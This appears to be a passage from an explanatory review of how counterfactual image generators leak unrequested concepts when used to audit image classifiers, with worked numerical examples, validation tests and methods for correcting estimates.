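The classifier may be causing what looks like severe leakage. If it learned from portraits in which nearly everyone with a beard is a man, it may label a face "man" because of the beard alone. Another result in the paper suggests the same. The adapter has an option that confines edits to the relevant part of the face. Turning it on reduced the visual change from beard edits from 0.080 to 0.033 on a standard measure, but the score for sex hardly moved, from 74.5 to 73.8. If changes elsewhere in the face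 had caused most of the misreadings, the score should have improved.

Other edits give clearer signs that written instructions can change too much. When the instruction was to change a person's age, Qwen-Image-Edit's portraits had the wrong sex in 16% of cases, according to the classifier. The other two commercial editors got the sex wrong in only 2%, but they made the requested change in age in only 34% and 44% of portraits, compared with 62% for Qwen-Image-Edit. An editor can therefore make few unwanted changes partly because it often fails to make the requested one, and a researcher who averages over its pictures will underestimate the concept's effect.

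### Bicycles and cars in text-to-image models

This evidence doesn't show whether current text-to-image models still add cars to pictures of bicycles. The tests of these editors cover faces, X-rays, brain scans and simple drawings, but don't count unrequested objects in street scenes. They also don't show that newer models fail only on rare combinations. The beard results concern a rare combination, and even there it is unclear how much of the apparent failure comes from the editors.

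Common pairs of objects are easy to overlook because the result doesn't look like a mistake. A picture of a bicycle next to a parked car would pass a test of whether pictures match their prompts if the prompt was "a bicycle". But if the car appeared only because of the bicycle, a researcher using the picture to measure the effect of bicycles on a classifier would count it as leakage.

Even a very good model can be expected to draw such cars, because captions leave things out. In a labelled collection, a 0 for "car" means that the photograph has no car, whereas a caption that doesn't mention a car only means that its writer didn't think the car worth mentioning, if there was one. Suppose 60 of 100 bicycle photographs show a car, and the captions mention it in half of those. Then 70 captions mention a bicycle but no car, and 30 of those 70 photographs show a car. A model that fits the data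 perfectly would therefore draw a car in about 43% of pictures when asked for "a bicycle". Writing "no cars" in the prompt may help, but the pictures then have to be checked for cars.

How much this distorts a measured effect depends on the pictures used for comparison. If the prompt without the bicycle is "a street", and 80% of those pictures contain cars, requesting a bicycle lowers the share with cars by 37 points, to 43%. A classifier that detects only cars would then seem to respond negatively to bicycles. If the comparison prompt is "an empty path", and 3% of those pictures contain cars, the same classifier would seem to respond positively, by 40 points. The generator and its rate of unrequested cars are the same in both cases.

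Editing a photograph gives the researcher more control, because bicycles and cars usually occupy separate parts of a street. The researcher can mark a stretch of pavement for the new bicycle and put the rest of the photograph in the keep mask. Cars then can't appear in the protected area, however strongly the model associates them with bicycles. The mask has to leave room for the bicycle's shadow and reflections, and the model may still put a rider on the saddle. The measured effect also depends on where the bicycle goes and how much space it gets, so the researcher would need to repeat the edit with different positions and sizes and average the results.

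## Checks when the true effect is unknown

An auditor explaining a real classifier usually cannot find a concept's true effect. The auditor can still run tests whose answers are known in advance, check the generated images for unrequested changes, and correct the estimate for any changes found.

### Controls with a known answer

Goyal and colleagues proposed two such checks and ran them on their coloured digits. In the positive control, the concept is the class label itself. Turning a 3 into an 8 should move nearly all of a good classifier's probability from one answer to the other, giving an effect close to 0.2, the maximum for ten classes. The measured effect was 0.152. In the negative control, each image had a 50% chance of getting a dummy concept, whatever the digit. The dummy should not affect the classifier's output, and its measured effect was 0.003. They warn that failing either test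 suggests the estimates are badly wrong, but passing both doesn't show that they are right.

The positive control detects a generator that does not respond to its labels. But it has no threshold for passing, and 0.152 is the value expected if about a quarter of the requests had failed completely. Leakage can also improve the result. In the worked example with cars and bicycles, a generator that added cars along with the bicycles raised the estimate for "bicycle" from 0.80 to 0.88.

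The negative control can't reveal leakage, because a well-fitted generator leaks in proportion to the correlation between the requested concept and the others, and the control's coin toss is uncorrelated with any other concept. A generator that draws a bicycle beside every car would therefore pass.

The dummy can also fail to reveal errors caused by redrawing a photograph. Suppose the auditor uses EncDec-CaCE, which compares each photograph with a redrawn version, and redrawing adds a blur that lowers the score by 0.10. The blur adds 0.10 to the measured effect for photographs that have the concept and subtracts 0.10 for those that lack it. If the dummy is in half the photographs, these errors cancel. If the real concept is in a tenth of them, the average effect is 0.08 too low. A dummy as common as the real concept would reveal this error.

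Simple edits, such as brightening a picture, can provide another comparison. *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers* tested a classifier that labels faces "attractive" or not. Brightening the pictures changed 19.2% of the labels, and giving people brown hair and pale skin changed 18.6%. But brightening changed labels about equally in both directions, while 94% of the changes after the hair and skin edit were toward "attractive". This shows that the classifier's response to the hair and skin edit was more than general instability, but not whether the generator changed anything besides hair and skin.

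To reveal leakage, a negative control needs a concept that the classifier ignores but that is correlated with one it uses. Goyal and colleagues didn't try this, but the formula for leakage suggests how an auditor could do it:

1. Paste a small grey square into the corner of some test photographs and check that the classifier's scores stay the same. This needs no generator.
2. Paste the square into 90% of the generator's training photographs that contain a bicycle and 10% of those that don't.
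3. Train the generator with a label for the square instead of the concept under study, and keep all the other labels planned for the audit.
4. Estimate the effect of the square, which should be 0.

In the worked example, a well-fitted generator with the square as its only label would give an effect of 0.64 for the classifier. If adding the other labels removes the confounding, the effect should be close to 0.

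This test can still make the method look more reliable than it is. A square in a corner is probably easier to separate from a bicycle than a car is, and the auditor must already suspect that bicycles are the confounder. To avoid having to guess, the auditor could paste the square mostly into photographs with high classifier scores, which would correlate it with everything the classifier responds to. Most real concepts would face a milder test, so a bad result would be a warning about missing labels but wouldn't give the size of the error for cars. Both versions also require training a generator, which is rarely practical for a large text-to-image model.

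### Composition, reversibility and effectiveness

Researchers who build generators for counterfactual images mostly use three other tests, which Monteiro, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) set out in *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models*. Here $G(x, a, a^*)$ is the picture that the generator makes from a picture $x$ when its labels change from $a$ to $a^*$, and $d$ is a distance between pictures.

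- **Composition** is the ability to leave a picture alone when no label changes. The error is $d\big(x,\, G(x, a, a)\big)$, and repeating the step several times shows what the generator gradually damages.
- **Reversibility** is the ability to undo an edit. The error is $d\big(x,\, G(G(x, a, a^*), a^*, a)\big)$.
- **Effectiveness** is the ability to produce the intended labels. A separate classifier reads each label from $G(x, a, a^*)$, and the researcher compares the result with $a^*$. This covers the labels that should have stayed the same as well as the one that should have changed.

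Monteiro and colleagues tested the measures on coloured digits. The table shows the results of changing the digit while asking for the same colour. The colour error is a percentage of the full range of hues.

| Generator | Composition error | Reversibility error | Digit as requested | Colour error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns the original picture | 0.00 | 0.00 | 10.5% | 1.4 |
| Autoencoder without its encoder | 19.04 | 19.04 | 97.1% | 1.3 |
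| Autoencoder, colours independent of digits | 5.98 | 7.67 | 98.7% | 1.3 |
| Autoencoder, each digit with its own range of colours | 9.20 | 11.42 | 97.1% | 10.7 |
| Autoencoder, the same with 1% random colours, resampled | 6.67 | 8.42 | 99.1% | 2.3 |

A program that returns the image unchanged gets a perfect score on two of the three measures. Without its encoder, the autoencoder draws a new digit that has the right labels but is unrelated to the original, so it does well only on effectiveness. *Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* (2024) concludes that the measures can identify the best generator only if one generator scores best on all three.

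The colour column can reveal leakage. When each digit had its own range of colours in training, the autoencoder still drew the requested digit 97% of the time, but the colour error was eight times as large as when digit and colour were independent. An auditor who checked only the requested change would have missed this. In the bottom row, 1% of the training images had random colours, and the researchers resampled the data to make digit and colour independent. Resampling removed most of the leakage, but the researchers had to know about the correlation and have labels for both concepts.

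*Benchmarking Counterfactual Image Generation* (Melistas, Spyrou and colleagues, 2024) compares three kinds of generator on synthetic digits, celebrity portraits and brain scans. It leaves out reversibility because some edits have no exact reverse, and adds measures of realism and of how little each edit changes. A hierarchical autoencoder, which stores its code in many layers, did best on most tests. For portraits with two labels, its composition error was 0.063 on a scale of perceived difference, compared with 0.295 for an ordinary autoencoder and 0.290 for a generator trained against a second network. After ten repetitions, the errors were 0.200, 0.424 and 0.462 respectively.

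The winner was much better at preserving labels than at changing them. In portraits with four labels, its F1 score for age, where 1 is perfect, was about 0.9 after edits to other attributes but only 0.65 after edits to age itself. An auditor who used it to measure the effect of age would probably underestimate that effect. The hierarchical autoencoder had also ignored the requested labels until the researchers trained it further, using classifiers to check the results. The work on attribute amplification showed that such training can reward exaggeration, so a high effectiveness score may come partly from having been trained against classifiers.

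Newer generators do better on some of these measures. In *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026) changed the direction of the beam in chest X-rays. Their model produced the requested view in 99.6% of cases, compared with 97.6% for a hierarchical autoencoder. A classifier identified the patient's original sex in 94.8% of the new model's images and 73.4% of the autoencoder's. For fluid around the lungs, however, the new model scored 72.6%, lower than an ordinary diffusion model at 75.9%.

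### Passing the tests with the wrong causes

Monteiro and colleagues explain that the three properties hold in every structural causal model. A generator that satisfies them perfectly therefore behaves like some causal model, though possibly the wrong one.

A generator that adds a bicycle whenever someone requests a car, and removes it when the car is removed, would get full marks on all three measures unless someone also checked for bicycles. The picture stays the same when the request doesn't change, adding and then removing the car restores the original, and the car appears every time it is requested. Similarly, the generator that reverses people's smiles whenever it changes their age would pass if "smiling" had no label.

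Reversibility does catch some leakage. In *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance*, for example, strong guidance added extra skin markers to a mammogram, and they remained after the researchers changed the breast density back. But the test misses any leak that disappears when the edit is reversed. *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (2025) suggests a stricter version of composition, which compares the result of making several edits one at a time with the result of making them all at once. The generators that add bicycles and reverse smiles could pass this test too, because their mistakes depend only on the starting and final labels.

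A low composition error is even less informative about leakage, because the test never changes a label. *Causal-Adapter* reduced this error by up to 86% on celebrity portraits, but a classifier often misjudged the person's sex after the method edited the beard.

Labelling more concepts helps with effectiveness, but the target labels $a^*$ come from a causal graph. If the graph has an arrow from cars to bicycles, adding a bicycle when editing cars can count as correct. *To do(x) or not to do(x)* tests this dependence on the graph using digits from a process the researchers wrote themselves. They trained 12 generators and compared the features in the edited pictures with the true distribution. Where one feature affected another, only the generators with the correct graph changed the right features. An auditor with ordinary photographs can't make this comparison because the true process is unknown.

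*Counterfactual (Non-)identifiability of Learned Structural Causal Models* proposes estimating the worst error that could occur in a learned model's counterfactual answers. The estimate was negligible for a synthetic process where the data determine those answers, and it gave informative limits for another where the data don't. A large worst-case error would justify an auditor's caution more than a good composition score would justify confidence.

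### When the measuring classifier is biased

Effectiveness also depends on the classifier that labels the images, which may have learned the same correlations as the generator. As with the beard edits, its labels may then show a change of sex that didn't happen. It can also miss a real change if, for example, it recognises women mostly by their long hair. When an edit gives a woman a beard and a man's face but leaves her hair long, it may still label the image "woman".

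Monteiro and colleagues measured this problem on their digits. A classifier trained on digits with independent colours recognised 99.2% of the digits in a test set where colour and digit were unrelated, and its average colour error was 1.4. One trained on the correlated version, with 1% random colours, recognised 90.7%, and its average colour error was 6.3. Resampling the correlated training data improved these figures to 96.7% and 4.1. The weaker classifiers ranked the generators in almost the same order.

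That is reassuring for someone who only has to choose between generators. But an auditor who wants to correct an estimate also needs to know the size of the leak, which a biased classifier can get wrong even when it ranks the generators correctly.

The obvious precaution is to test the measuring classifier on real photographs of unusual combinations, such as short-haired women, but there may be too few photographs of women with beards. Rare labels cause trouble even without a correlation. In the benchmark by Melistas and colleagues, the F1 score for baldness after an age edit was about 0.02 for all three generators. The researchers thought this was probably because bald people are so rare in the training data.

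### People as the measuring instrument

People can check pictures without having learned from the generator's training data. In *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) based an audit on such checks to find out what makes classifiers mistake women for men, or men for women. An earlier study using the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, which contains photographs of members of six national parliaments, had found by far the most errors for darker-skinned women.

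Balakrishnan and colleagues had people rate 5,000 faces from StyleGAN2, an existing face generator, and used the ratings to find directions in its latent code that change skin colour, hair length and perceived gender. At first, shortening the hair also made faces look more masculine. They reduced this effect by adjusting each direction so that moving along it wouldn't change the linear predictions for the other rated attributes. They then made 1,000 sets of eight faces, with one face for each combination of light or dark skin, short or longer hair, and male or female appearance.

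To check whether the edits had worked, the researchers had five people rate each face for seven attributes, including age, makeup and facial hair, and for whether it looked fake. Including the 5,000 earlier faces, this came to 520,000 ratings, which took about ten hours to collect and cost about $6,200, at 1.2 cents each. If the program was meant to generate a woman but people saw a man, the researchers counted the face as a man. They then removed fake-looking and ambiguous faces, followed by children and teenagers, which left 5,335 of the original 8,000.

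They tested two gender classifiers of their own. On the parliamentary photographs, both did worst on darker-skinned women, as the commercial systems in the earlier study had. On the generated faces, skin colour made almost no difference. Facial hair, gender, makeup, hair length and age had significant effects in a regression that predicted the classifiers' errors from all the rated attributes. The researchers' explanation is that errors caused by short hair look like errors caused by dark skin in the parliamentary photographs, because hardly any of the light-skinned women in them have short hair.

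The results from the photographs suggest training on more pictures of darker-skinned women, while those from the generated faces suggest adding pictures of short-haired women and long-haired men of every skin colour. Whatever causes the errors, the photographs still correctly show which people in that collection are affected.

The finding about skin colour is less secure than the one about hair, because the researchers found two unintended changes in the generated faces and could adjust for only one. Lengthening a man's hair often gave him a beard, but people had rated facial hair, so the regression could adjust for it. Turning a dark-skinned man into a woman tended to add earrings, which nobody had rated. If the classifiers took earrings as a sign of a woman, they would have done better on these faces than on darker-skinned women without earrings, which could have hidden an effect of skin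 colour. StyleGAN2 also tended to produce white faces, and the study didn't test the commercial systems on generated faces.

*Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition* (Liang, Perona and Balakrishnan, 2023) did find that three face recognition systems were less accurate for Black and East Asian faces than for white ones. The study used 10,200 generated faces, combined into 48,000 pairs, and 555,000 human ratings. Because generated faces have no real identity, people judged whether each pair showed the same person. The ratings also confirmed that the edits to age and expression worked as intended. However, the study used a classifier's labels to find the directions for race and gender. The 2020 study had generally avoided this because a classifier's biases could enter the method through its labels.

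What people are asked to judge also matters. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers*, human evaluators couldn't distinguish the edited faces from faces redrawn without an edit. This tests realism, so it can miss unrequested changes that look real, such as added earrings.

### Subtracting the leakage

Once people have marked the concepts in the generated pictures, the auditor can correct the estimate. Take the worked example again, in which cars add 0.10 to the bicycle score and bicycles add 0.80. The generator draws bicycles in 90% of the pictures requested with a car and 10% of those without, so the measured effect of a car is 0.74. Sorting the pictures by what they show gives these average scores:

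| | Bicycle | No bicycle |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 0.95 | 0.15 |
| No car | 0.85 | 0.05 |

A bicycle adds 0.80 in both rows, and requesting a car raises the share of bicycles by 0.80. Leakage therefore accounts for $0.80 \times 0.80 = 0.64$ of the measured effect, and the remaining 0.10 is the true effect of a car. In general, the bias formula gives

$$\text{corrected effect} = \frac{\text{measured effect} - \sum_{j \neq 0} b_j\,\Delta_j}{\Delta_0},$$

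where $b_j$ is what concept $j$ adds to the score, $\Delta_j$ is how much more often it appears after the request, and $\Delta_0$ is the same figure for the requested concept. In the earlier case where only 60% of the requested cars appeared and the measured effect was 0.38, this gives $(0.38 - 0.32)/0.60 = 0.10$ again.

The marks have to be accurate. Suppose a program, rather than a person, marks the bicycles. It finds 90% of them and reports a bicycle in 5% of the pictures that have none. It would measure the rise in bicycles as 0.68 instead of 0.80. Even with the right value for the effect of a bicycle, the corrected effect of a car would be about 0.20, twice the true one. Dividing the measured rise by $0.90 - 0.05$ fixes this, but only if the program makes the same errors with and without a car in the picture. A program that has learned to associate bicycles with cars makes different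 errors in the two cases.

**Interactions** make the corrected effect depend on which figure the auditor uses when subtracting the bicycle's contribution. In the earlier case where a car adds 0.10 only if there is no bicycle, the measured effect was 0.65. A bicycle adds 0.80 in pictures without a car and 0.70 in pictures with one, so the corrected effect is 0.01 or 0.09 respectively. It is better to compare pictures with and without a car separately for each bicycle status, then average the two differences, weighted by how common each status is in the photographs of interest. If half the photographs contain bicycles, this gives the true average of 0.05. The number of groups doubles with each added concept.

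**Too few clean pictures** make the correction unreliable. Suppose the generator draws 1,000 pictures with a car and 1,000 without, and bicycles appear in 98% of the first group and 2% of the second. Only 20 pictures show a car alone and 20 show a bicycle alone. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.2 among pictures with the same objects, the 95% margin of error for the car's effect is about ±0.06, which is large for an effect of 0.10. Drawing more pictures helps, but they also have to be marked. If every picture with a car also has a bicycle, drawing more won't help. The few clean pictures may also be unusual in other ways. If cars without bicycles are mostly on motorways, for example, the comparison will include the effect of the motorway.

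**Changes that the concept really causes** belong in its total effect. In the earlier ageing example, subtracting the whole contribution of grey hair leaves the direct effect of 0.30. To get the total effect of 0.46, the auditor has to subtract only the part of the rise in grey hair that ageing didn't cause, and measuring that part requires information from outside the generated pictures.

**Unmarked concepts** are the hardest problem, because nothing in the calculation shows that they are missing. Suppose asphalt adds 0.20 to the score and appears in 80% of the pictures with a car and 30% of those without, whether or not there is a bicycle. The car's measured effect rises to 0.84. After subtracting the bicycles' contribution, the auditor would report 0.20, twice the true effect.

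The auditor can at least calculate how large such a leak would have to be to explain the whole result. A corrected effect of 0.20 could come entirely from an unmarked concept that adds 0.40 to the score and appears 50 percentage points more often when the request includes a car. For a corrected effect of 0.80, the unmarked concept would have to add at least 0.80, even if it appeared only when a car was requested, and people looking through the pictures would probably notice it. If the auditor won't assume any limit on unmarked concepts, only the Manski bounds remain, and they never show whether the effect is positive or negative.
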